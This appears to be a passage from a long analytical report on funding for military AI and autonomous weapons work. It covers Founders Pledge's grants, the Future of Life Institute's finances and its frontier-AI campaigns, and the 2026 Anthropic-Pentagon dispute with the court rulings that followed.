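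One participant said that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the years before, and Founders Pledge's observer agreed. That is hard to believe, because the field was small but Founders Pledge didn't start it. Open Philanthropy had already paid for a working group on military AI at the same think tank. On the 2021 CNAS panel *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, Paul Scharre also thanked the Carnegie Corporation of New York for funding an earlier report on the subject.

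CNAS (2024) published a report on such rules the following March. The workshop's participants included American officials and military officers, so they were well placed to use the results. But the charity acknowledged that the ideas would make no real difference until governments adopted them.

### Where the fund's money went

The CNAS grant is the clearest example of the fund supporting work that Ruhl recommended. Founders Pledge also funded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as part of its military AI grantmaking, and the lab worked with OpenAI on a paper about confidence-building measures. But by 2025, most of the fund's grants were for other subjects. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists $1,676,315 in grants to ten recipients. The amounts below are rounded, and some grants would fit in more than one row.

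| Main subject | Recipients in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute, $400,000; Pacific Forum, $250,000; Inter Mediate, $40,000 | $690,000 |
| Advanced AI | CNAS, $250,000; INHR, $200,000; Institute for Security and Technology, $140,000; Tarbell Center, $100,000; Brookings-Hoover, $50,000 | $740,000 |
| AI and biosecurity | Institute for Progress, $150,000 | $150,000 |
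| AI in arms control training | Arms Control Negotiation Academy, $100,000 | $100,000 |

None of these grants is mainly about autonomous weapons. The one to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy comes closest, but it mostly funds teaching negotiators about advanced AI. Even CNAS received its 2025 grant for a dialogue on AI governance among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which matter for their role in making chips.

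The fund did follow Ruhl's preference for diplomacy. Six of its ten grants, worth about $930,000 in total, paid for unofficial dialogues. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to American backchannels. If that estimate is right, the fund supplied between about a quarter and nearly all of that money.

In 2026 the fund moved further towards frontier AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth $1,164,600. The fund paid $964,600 of this, and members of the charity's community gave the rest. The largest grant gave the research group FAR.AI $500,000 to test whether models manipulate people. The charity argued that European regulators needed such tests before they gained new powers in August. That is a reasonable case for urgency, but neglectedness is a weaker argument here than in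 unofficial diplomacy, because much larger donors also fund tests of frontier models. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to OpenMined was more than nine times as large as the five grants combined.

The fund again supported work on military AI that October, giving $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk with the Berkeley lab and the UN's disarmament research institute, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. The results are meant to inform UN processes, so the charity evidently sees some value in multilateral work.

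A lack of money doesn't explain the small sums for military AI. The fund received $8.25 million in 2025 and still had $7.46 million in early December. Ruhl had written that both qualified people and funding were in short supply, and the shortage of people may be the more serious obstacle.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear launch

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Lerner wrote in his 2026 retrospective that the charity had funded US-China AI dialogues that "preceded" this commitment. He later made the stronger claim that the commitment was "the product of years of patient, often boring work".

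The timing makes some influence possible. In September 2023 Founders Pledge advised outside donors on a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum for US-China nuclear dialogues. In 2024 it coordinated $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment, partly for Track II talks on extreme risks from frontier AI. It also supported US-China dialogues on AI run by INHR. INHR taught policymakers about AI and biological risks at that year's summit on military AI in Seoul, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. None of the grant descriptions mentions control of nuclear launch, although participants in a nuclear dialogue could easily have discussed it.

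The statement also has other plausible causes. The United States needed no persuading, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop". Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI that month. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had also run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. The only Brookings grant in the fund's 2025 report came after the statement.

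Track II talks may well have helped persuade Xi to agree, because Chinese experts could find out what the Americans meant before their government committed itself. But China also gave up little by agreeing, unless it had planned to let a computer launch its missiles. An official could settle whether the talks mattered by tracing the wording to a particular meeting, but people at such meetings usually promise not to say who proposed what. Years of unofficial talks probably made the statement somewhat more likely. The charity's grants started late in that process, so it can claim only a small part of the credit.

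The statement is also a modest achievement by Ruhl's own standards because it doesn't address automation bias. A president who launched missiles because of a false alarm would still meet the requirement for human control.

### The forecasts four years later

Lerner also checks some of the predictions in Ruhl's report. Ruhl cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of the chance of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and the question resolved "no" in January 2025. Lerner doesn't repeat the probability, and without it the result is little help in judging the forecast, which would look much better at 10% than at 90%.

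Lerner thinks it was a close call because, he writes, "slaughterbots" are now a regular feature of the battlefield in Ukraine. Small armed drones certainly are, but his claim is too strong. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, it is still unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone in battle. His point about cost is better supported, since Ukraine's drones seem to kill soldiers for around $1,000 each.

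Ruhl also predicted a race to the bottom on safety and dangerously fast battlefield decisions. Founders Pledge suggests that such decisions may already have occurred in American operations against Iran, and reports that AI let the Israeli military strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. Neither case confirms the main strategic worry, that speed will cause a war between nuclear powers. The harm in Gaza is the kind that humanitarian groups have campaigned against, and it shows that automation can be disastrous for civilians even without a war between great powers.

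The look back also cites a newer Metaculus forecast, which gives a 75% chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Lerner calls this perhaps the most concerning sign for the future. Ruhl's rules aren't much help with it, because better communication between American and Chinese admirals won't keep cheap drones from criminals. A treaty that stopped factories from mass-producing these drones might, so on this point the look back supports the campaigners.

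### The treaty campaigners' reply

Campaigners object first to leaving out smaller states, whose people are often the ones these weapons threaten. A US-China agreement on naval drones would not help civilians under drone attack in Sudan. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, argued that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out, and wanted countries that support rules to build on the leadership of the Global South. She also listed unforeseen escalation among the dangers, so humanitarian and strategic organizations differ less than Ruhl's summary suggests.

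They also fear that voluntary steps will entrench the weapons. An agreement on how autonomous warships should signal to each other assumes that navies will have them, and governments can then cite it whenever someone asks for a ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that some policymakers expect overly modest measures to rule out stronger ones later, while others see them as steps towards binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that more discussion in Geneva was not enough and that states must prohibit anti-personnel weapons. In a submission to the UN, WILPF rejected governance altogether and called for a ban on all military use of AI.

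The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that modest measures block stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missile defences on 26 May 1972, the day after they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But that treaty let both sides keep the weapons it limited, and neither had to treat them as illegitimate. The campaigners want to stigmatize autonomous weapons, which is harder to do while writing rules for their use. They have a good case for anti-personnel drones, which Aguirre thought had little value to major powers. But few navies will give up uncrewed ships because of stigma, so there is much less to lose by writing rules for those ships.

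Ruhl's approach has its own problem because it depends heavily on two governments. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 security strategy, and that the Pentagon followed with a plan to speed up its use of AI. Even a government that wants to dominate has reasons to avoid an accidental war, and confidence-building measures require much less of it than a ban does. But a donor who chose these measures in 2022 because they were more tractable should now be less confident that they are.

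## The Future of Life Institute's turn to frontier AI after 2021

Ruhl advised donors to leave the campaign for a ban to others. One of those others, the Future of Life Institute, had just become rich. Its revenue rose from $482,479 in 2020 to $549,531,672 in 2021, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which compiles the institute's tax filings. Since then it has become much better known for its letters about frontier AI than for its work on drones, but its accounts and annual reports suggest that the weapons work continued, and probably grew a little, while the work on frontier AI became far larger.

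### The Buterin gift

Almost all the new money came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He gave cryptocurrency, which is why published figures for the gift differ by more than $100 million. In its tax filing for 2021 the institute reported contributions of $670.5 million, investment income of $2.6 million and a loss of $123.6 million on assets it had sold. In millions of dollars:

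$$670.5 + 2.6 - 123.6 = 549.5$$

Intellispect, a site that reprints more lines of the same filing, lists non-cash contributions of $665,882,523. The $665.8 million in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a site run by a conservative think tank, and in much of the press coverage evidently comes from this figure. So $665.8 million is what the coins were worth on paper when the institute received them, and $550 million is its revenue for the year, after it had sold many of them for less.

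Someone who owns a large share of a minor cryptocurrency can't sell it all at the quoted price, because the sales push the price down. Shiba Inu's price fell 33% when Buterin gave 10% of all available coins to Covid relief in India in May 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Buterin's gift to the institute was reportedly in the same coin.

The institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its financial statements. Subtracting both years' losses from the gift's original value leaves about $390 million, a better measure of what the gift was worth to the institute than either of the usual figures.

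Most of this money soon left the institute's own accounts. The institute made $372.7 million in grants in 2022, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. But at least half of the grant money went to related organizations. Kindora, which compiles data on grants, lists $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation. Siviq, a similar site, gives Lightcone's 2022 revenue as $163.3 million, which is consistent with the grant Kindora lists.

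Lightcone acts as an endowment and sends money back when the institute needs it. In 2025 it supplied $45.2 million, all but about $37,000 of the institute's contributions, according to the institute's audited *Financial Statements*. Lightcone's transfers also explain why the institute put its total income for 2024 at about $85,000 but reported revenue of $21.3 million to the tax authorities. Kindora lists a grant of $21,050,000 from Lightcone to the institute and dates it to 2026, but that grant plus the $85,000 comes within $2,000 of the contributions in the 2024 filing.

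The table below gives the institute's finances in millions of dollars. "Own work" is everything except grants, including overheads.

| Year | Revenue | Total spending | Grants | Own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no breakdown | no breakdown |
| 2021 | 549.5 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | −85.6 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
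| 2025 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 |

The last column best shows how active the institute was, because the jump in grants in 2022 was largely a transfer to its own endowment. Spending on its own work rose nearly eightfold in four years.

Buterin attached no conditions to the gift. He has "no formal or informal role" in the institute's decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, so the institute could have spent the money on work toward a weapons treaty.

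### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

The institute's grants in 2021 showed little sign of its later priorities. It gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for work supporting the institute's own mission and $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "truth-finding tools". The third and smallest grant, $120,000 to the nonprofit The Future Society, paid for advocacy on the EU AI Act.

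The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a month before Buterin's gifts made the news. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use, so it set strict rules for a program that screened job applicants but largely left out general-purpose models with no particular use. The institute wanted the law to cover the models themselves, and it lobbied for this through position papers and meetings rather than open letters with famous signatories.

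The Act entered into force in August 2024 with duties for the developers of general-purpose models. In its annual report for 2024, the institute claims to have helped shape the Act through "years of dedicated policy work". That is plausible, because few other groups were pressing for those rules in 2021. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably did more to persuade European politicians that a law on AI had to cover general-purpose models. Since the Act passed, the institute has run a website for looking up the Act's provisions and a newsletter on how the EU is applying it.

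None of this helped the weapons campaign, because the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Aguirre had complained in 2020 that international bodies left military matters out of their AI discussions to make agreement easier. The institute then spent years improving the Act, which also left them out.

### The letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. About a week later, the institute published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree.

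Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed one of the earlier letters about weapons, also signed the pause letter. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Yann LeCun had signed a weapons letter too, but they didn't sign this one. All three were building large models for a living. They gave up little by opposing autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017, since they had no plans to make them, but a pause would have stopped their main work.

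In its annual report for 2023, the institute reported more than 33,000 signatures on its 2023 letter, the one that made it famous. By December 2025 its list of open letters showed only 31,810, perhaps because it had removed names it couldn't verify. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, for which the institute is now less known, had slightly more signatures, with 34,378 by May 2026, but it was published eight years earlier.

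No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July. In September the institute marked the end of the six months with a video and an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, in which Aguirre argued that slowing down had become even more urgent.

In November 2023 Britain held the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. The institute had circulated a draft declaration beforehand and recommended that governments meet again every six months. South Korea and France agreed to hold the next two summits. Tegmark, who attended, said he had hoped for such a meeting for about ten years.

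The institute believes its letter "catalyzed a global conversation". The letter made the subject easier to raise by giving journalists and ministers a list of respectable people who were worried. But its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which tens of millions of people were already using. The Bletchley statement contained no binding commitments. In that respect it achieved less than the CCW, which has at least produced protocols that restrict mines and lasers.

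The institute then began to push for specific laws. In October 2023, it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group, calling for three American policies to address both present harms and future threats. In 2024, it focused its American work on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. The institute predicted that similar efforts would soon succeed. California passed SB 53 the following year, though that law mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

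In 2024 the institute also began the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices. The experts examined OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and concluded that those aiming for artificial general intelligence had no adequate plan for keeping it under control. The institute has promised to keep updating the index, perhaps because it can do so without anyone's agreement.

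### The Statement on Superintelligence

In the autumn of 2025 the institute asked for much more. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed "safely and controllably" and strong public support for doing so.

The signatories were more varied than before. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The statement had 106,385 signatures in December 2025 and 134,015 by November 2026, according to the institute's list.

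The pause would have let laboratories resume after six months even if nobody had learned anything about safety. Under the 2025 proposal, developers would have to wait until they had convinced other people, and the ban would be permanent if scientists never agreed. This makes sense if superintelligence could kill everyone, since a mistake couldn't be undone. It will seem far too strict to someone who expects such a system to cure cancer and thinks loss of control is unlikely.

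It also raises a problem that campaigners against autonomous weapons know well, how to define what a government should prohibit. "More powerful than GPT-4" was already vague, but officials could have approximated it with a limit on computing power. Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, which a developer may not know until after training it. An enforceable law would need to stop companies before then, at a measurable threshold that the one-sentence statement doesn't give.

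The statement hasn't produced a prohibition, but it brought the institute's position on frontier AI into line with its position on weapons. In January 2015 the institute hadn't called for a ban on either. That July it helped researchers call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and ten years later it called for one on the most advanced AI.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute brought about 90 leaders to a secret conference in New Orleans, and they learned who else was attending only when they arrived. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) dates the conference to January 2025, but January 2026 seems more likely because the resulting campaign, Protect What's Human, appeared in March 2026. The campaign included $8 million of advertising and a declaration signed by more than 700 public figures from both the left and the right.

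The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes companies replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. It calls for AI that extends human abilities, protects dignity and liberty, and strengthens communities. The institute's short summary of the declaration mentions neither extinction nor weapons. The aim seems to be to build a political coalition large enough to outweigh the companies' lobbyists, and a warning about superintelligence alone might not attract enough supporters.

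It is too early to tell whether the coalition will last. Trade unionists and religious conservatives can easily agree that AI should serve people, but they may disagree about almost any bill that puts this into practice. The $8 million is more than the institute spent on its own work in all of 2023. If the money went through one of the institute's sister organizations, part of it may never appear in the institute's accounts.

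The institute kept military AI on its agenda alongside the campaign. Its newsletter of 1 April opened with the question of what it means to be "pro-human" and also covered a proposed moratorium on data centres and news about military AI. In September the institute co-sponsored the forum on autonomous weapons in New York, and in November Tegmark complained about the outcome in Geneva.

### Weapons work after the gift

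The institute followed its second *Slaughterbots* film with a monthly newsletter and Autonomous Weapons Watch, a database of weapons that companies are developing or selling. It publishes both on its website about autonomous weapons. The database could be more useful to diplomats than another film, since the Russian ambassador had dismissed the first film as science fiction and would have more trouble dismissing a weapon that a company already sells.

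The arguments on the weapons website have also changed since the 2015 letter, which was mostly about an arms race and cheap weapons reaching the wrong people. The website adds that designers deliberately make these weapons unpredictable so that enemies can't anticipate them. It gives a section to the worry that governments will go to war more readily when it means losing fewer of their own people, which the letter mentioned only briefly. It also repeats the campaigners' objections about accountability and the laws of war, which the letter mostly left out.

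In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, Costa Rica held a regional conference on autonomous weapons. The institute "intensively advised and supported" the government, and the countries of the region agreed on a common position in favour of a treaty. Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria held conferences over the next fourteen months or so. The institute credits Costa Rica with setting off this "wave". The Costa Rican meeting probably served as a model, but Stop Killer Robots was also working with many of the same governments and helped organize the conference in Sierra Leone.

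At that meeting, in Freetown in April 2024, West African states discussed dangers that rarely come up in the American debate, such as recognition software trained on the wrong populations and armed groups in the Sahel acquiring autonomous weapons. The institute took part in that meeting and in another in Vienna later that month. It then published *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* for officials who have to negotiate on the subject without a technical background.

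The institute also worked on nuclear weapons, which doesn't fit neatly under either cause. In 2022 more than a thousand people, including seven Nobel laureates, signed its letter against reckless nuclear escalation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023). In 2023 it committed millions of dollars over three years to research on the effects of nuclear war, such as urban fires and failed harvests.

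The institute's 2023 film *Artificial Escalation* is about military AI but not autonomous weapons. In the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders have installed AI in the systems that control their forces, including nuclear forces. When a crisis begins, the software speeds up events, and the commanders have too little time to work out what is happening before the crisis gets worse. This scenario resembles the danger that worried Maas and colleagues, and later Ruhl, much more closely than a swarm of small drones does.

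### How the two lines compare

The institute doesn't publish its spending by cause. In 2023 and 2024 it divided its expenses into grants, education, policy and management. Policy spending rose from $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024, but those figures combine work on the AI Act, SB 1047, the Safety Index, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. The audited accounts for 2025 divide expenses by type, such as payroll, travel and marketing.

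Job titles give a rough idea of the split. In its 2023 report, the institute listed 21 staff besides its executive director, and only Anna Hehir had autonomous weapons in her title. A year later it listed 22. Hehir had become head of military AI, and Hamza Chaudhry, formerly a US policy specialist, had become lead for AI and national security. Several colleagues had titles tied to AI safety or civilian AI policy, but most had general jobs such as communications or operations.

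Suppose that one or two of the 22 people worked on military subjects in 2024 and that each person accounted for an equal share of the $9.0 million the institute spent on its own work. Then

$$\frac{1}{22} \times \$9.0\text{ million} \approx \$0.4\text{ million} \qquad \frac{2}{22} \times \$9.0\text{ million} \approx \$0.8\text{ million}$$

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, because the policy director and communications staff also work on weapons and Chaudhry's job covers more than weapons. But it suggests that the institute was spending at least as much on weapons work as in 2018, when the whole campaign cost less than $360,000. Weapons work probably fell from at most 12% of total spending to between 2% and 5%.

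The grants lean more heavily toward frontier AI. The 2023 report describes 16 grants to organizations, worth about $8.6 million in total, and none was for work on autonomous weapons. The closest was $252,000 to the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies the risks of competition between the United States and China. FAR.AI received $1.9 million for AI safety research, and the Alignment Research Center received $1.4 million for a team that tests whether models are becoming dangerous.

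One of the six grants the institute highlighted in 2024 was partly about weapons. The Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering, "autonomy and lethality" and cybersecurity. If the money was split equally among those four subjects, autonomous weapons got $375,000, about 9% of the $4.2 million in highlighted grants. The institute chose which grants to highlight, so they may not be typical.

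In 2025 the institute more than tripled its grants, to $26.7 million, and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications. Its accounts don't list recipients or campaigns, so outsiders can't tell how much of either sum went to work on autonomous weapons. According to the accounts, the institute's executive director sits on the boards of seven related organizations, which may run their own projects.

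The emphasis of the institute's annual reports also changed. The 2018 report opened its list of accomplishments with autonomous weapons. Tegmark and Aguirre's introduction to the 2023 report begins with the pause letter and never mentions autonomous weapons, though it does mention *Artificial Escalation*. The 2024 introduction lists the expansion of military AI work first among the responses to the year's setbacks. The weapons campaign became less prominent in 2023 and then recovered somewhat, so the institute doesn't appear to be winding it down.

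### Why the frontier work grew

Four explanations are common, and the dates help to separate them.

New money explains the size of the change. In 2020 the institute spent less than $470,000 and paid none of its officers. It had four employees by the end of 2021, more than twenty by 2024, and over 35 by 2026. On its old budget, it probably could not have lobbied in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento at once. But the new money came as an unconditional gift, which could equally have paid for thirty diplomats working on a weapons treaty, so money alone can't explain why the institute chose to spend it on frontier AI.

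The improvement in AI models explains the timing of the institute's public campaigns. The pause letter named GPT-4 and appeared days after its release, and Tegmark and Aguirre wrote that the progress of 2023 had confirmed their "long-standing concerns". But the improvement doesn't explain why the turn to frontier AI began, because the institute was already paying for advocacy on the AI Act in 2021, at least eleven months before ChatGPT was released.

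The deadlock in the UN talks led the institute to pursue its work on autonomous weapons in other forums, not to abandon it. The institute helped Costa Rica open a route outside the CCW, praised the Vienna conference for going beyond the "limited framework" of the Geneva talks, and reported that its efforts on autonomous weapons "expanded significantly in 2024". Frustration with the UN talks therefore does not explain the turn to frontier AI, although the timing fits. Tegmark had written in 2018 that the effort had "collapsed", and the review conference of December 2021 achieved almost nothing.

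The last explanation, that the institute always saw its weapons work as practice for dealing with artificial general intelligence, was one reason among several. It explains why Aguirre saw no conflict between the two causes better than it explains any change in the institute's priorities. Aguirre made the argument in 2020 and was executive director by the end of 2022, so it may well have influenced the institute's plans. He had also written that a treaty on powerful AI mattered more. But the weapons work grew after Bletchley, when governments began to discuss frontier AI directly and the institute had much less need for practice. The institute's weapons website also lists an AI arms race as only one of seven strategic and humanitarian risks, and nearly all the others are about what the weapons themselves would do.

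The institute's priorities changed less than all four explanations imply. It already called AI safety its "top priority" in 2018 and spent most of its money on research into general AI, though its weapons work got most of the publicity. After 2021 its campaigns shifted to match its grants. It expanded its frontier AI work many times over without dropping its weapons work, which stayed small and fairly steady.

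### Critics on both sides

Some AI researchers accused the institute of worrying about imaginary dangers while ignoring real ones. After the pause letter, Margaret Mitchell, who had led an ethics team at Google, told Reuters that some people didn't have the privilege of ignoring the harm AI was already doing. InfluenceWatch summarizes complaints from critics who gave job losses as an example of immediate harm. They also said the institute's proposals would help large companies, because limits on openly available models make it harder for start-ups to compete.

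Tegmark replied that people should take short-term and long-term risks equally seriously. The institute's joint letter with Encode Justice and its campaign against deepfakes were partly attempts to show that it gave both equal weight. The institute wrote that the coalition it built against deepfakes had also helped to support SB 1047.

The institute can answer the charge that it serves large companies by pointing out that it takes no money from them. It now names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies whose donations it refuses, although Musk paid for its first research grants. This shows that the companies don't buy its positions, but a rule can favour large firms even if they paid no one to support it. The better answer is that the pause letter and the superintelligence statement targeted the largest developers, which would have lost the most if governments had acted on either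 document.

The institute kept campaigning against weapons that may already be killing people, which most organizations worried about superintelligence have never done. Its frontier AI work didn't take money away from the weapons campaign, because both grew after 2021. The charge that future risks crowd out present ones therefore needs qualifying here. But a critic can fairly ask why the institute didn't do much more about weapons with its new wealth. Its 2025 marketing budget alone would have covered 25 years of Stop Killer Robots' small grants, at about $232,000 a year.

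The institute could reply that extinction is worse than any number of drone strikes, but that will convince only people who think AI has a real chance of causing it. It could also say, correctly, that more money wouldn't have changed much at the CCW in Geneva, where the main obstacle is that Russia and the United States can block any agreement. This is much less true of the regional conferences, where a modest amount of advice seems to have had a large effect. An extra million dollars a year for that work would have been a small expense for an organization spending $46 million.

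The opposite complaint, that talk of drones weakens the warning about advanced AI, came mostly from commenters on LessWrong and from people who thought *Slaughterbots* had distracted the public from self-improving AI. Little evidence supports it. The pause letter got worldwide attention sixteen months after the second drone film, and nothing suggests that ministers at Bletchley thought less of the weapons campaign's organizers because of it.

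There is also little sign that the weapons campaign helped the frontier AI work as Aguirre had hoped, because the countries the institute persuaded to support a treaty, such as Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, don't build frontier models.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration seems more likely than the institute's work on drones to blur its message about superintelligence. One or two people working on military AI take up little of the institute's time or publicity, whereas the declaration puts jobs, liberty and community life at the centre of an $8 million campaign. A politician who joins the campaign because she fears unemployment might drop her support for a ban if a company promised to protect jobs, even if its AI were no safer.

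## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Future of Life Institute has mostly treated autonomous weapons and frontier AI as separate subjects. A contract dispute in early 2026 involved both. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

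### What each side wanted in the contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the rules always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these rules and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's word, as the researchers who ended the KAIST boycott relied on the university's.

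In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

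Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in the uses Anthropic was refusing, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. But no American law bans autonomous weapons, so a contract for any lawful use would have let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for such weapons later.

Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous". The Pentagon could count a soldier's decision to launch a drone as human involvement. Critics had already found this loophole in the 2015 open letter.

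### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it set the weapons limit because current models are not reliable enough. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and said it had not accepted. He also wrote that the weapons need guardrails that don't yet exist. Better models and better guardrails would answer both objections. Amodei did not make the moral argument in the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge, that machines should never decide whom to kill.

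He objected on principle only to surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

Amodei may have had a broader motive. In an essay that January, he discussed autonomous weapons alongside surveillance and called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Kyle Bogosian had a similar worry about autocrats whose weapons follow every order, a problem that more reliable weapons would make worse. In the negotiations, though, Amodei based his argument on Claude's failure modes. He cited reliability again in a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, after the government had punished the company.

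Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, agreed with him. Shanahan wrote that no large language model in its current form belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

### From the ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the threats were contradictory because the first implied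 that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

The next afternoon Trump issued his order, which gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". That night, OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified network.

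Negotiations continued for a few days. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the label the same day.

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

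The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, handled the other label and refused to suspend it in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorized work. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

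Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explained that the judges in the majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. Lin had found that Claude can't be updated like ordinary software. Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations, so the majority's fear has some basis, but it applies to every company's models.

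The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on the legal site Lawfare, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

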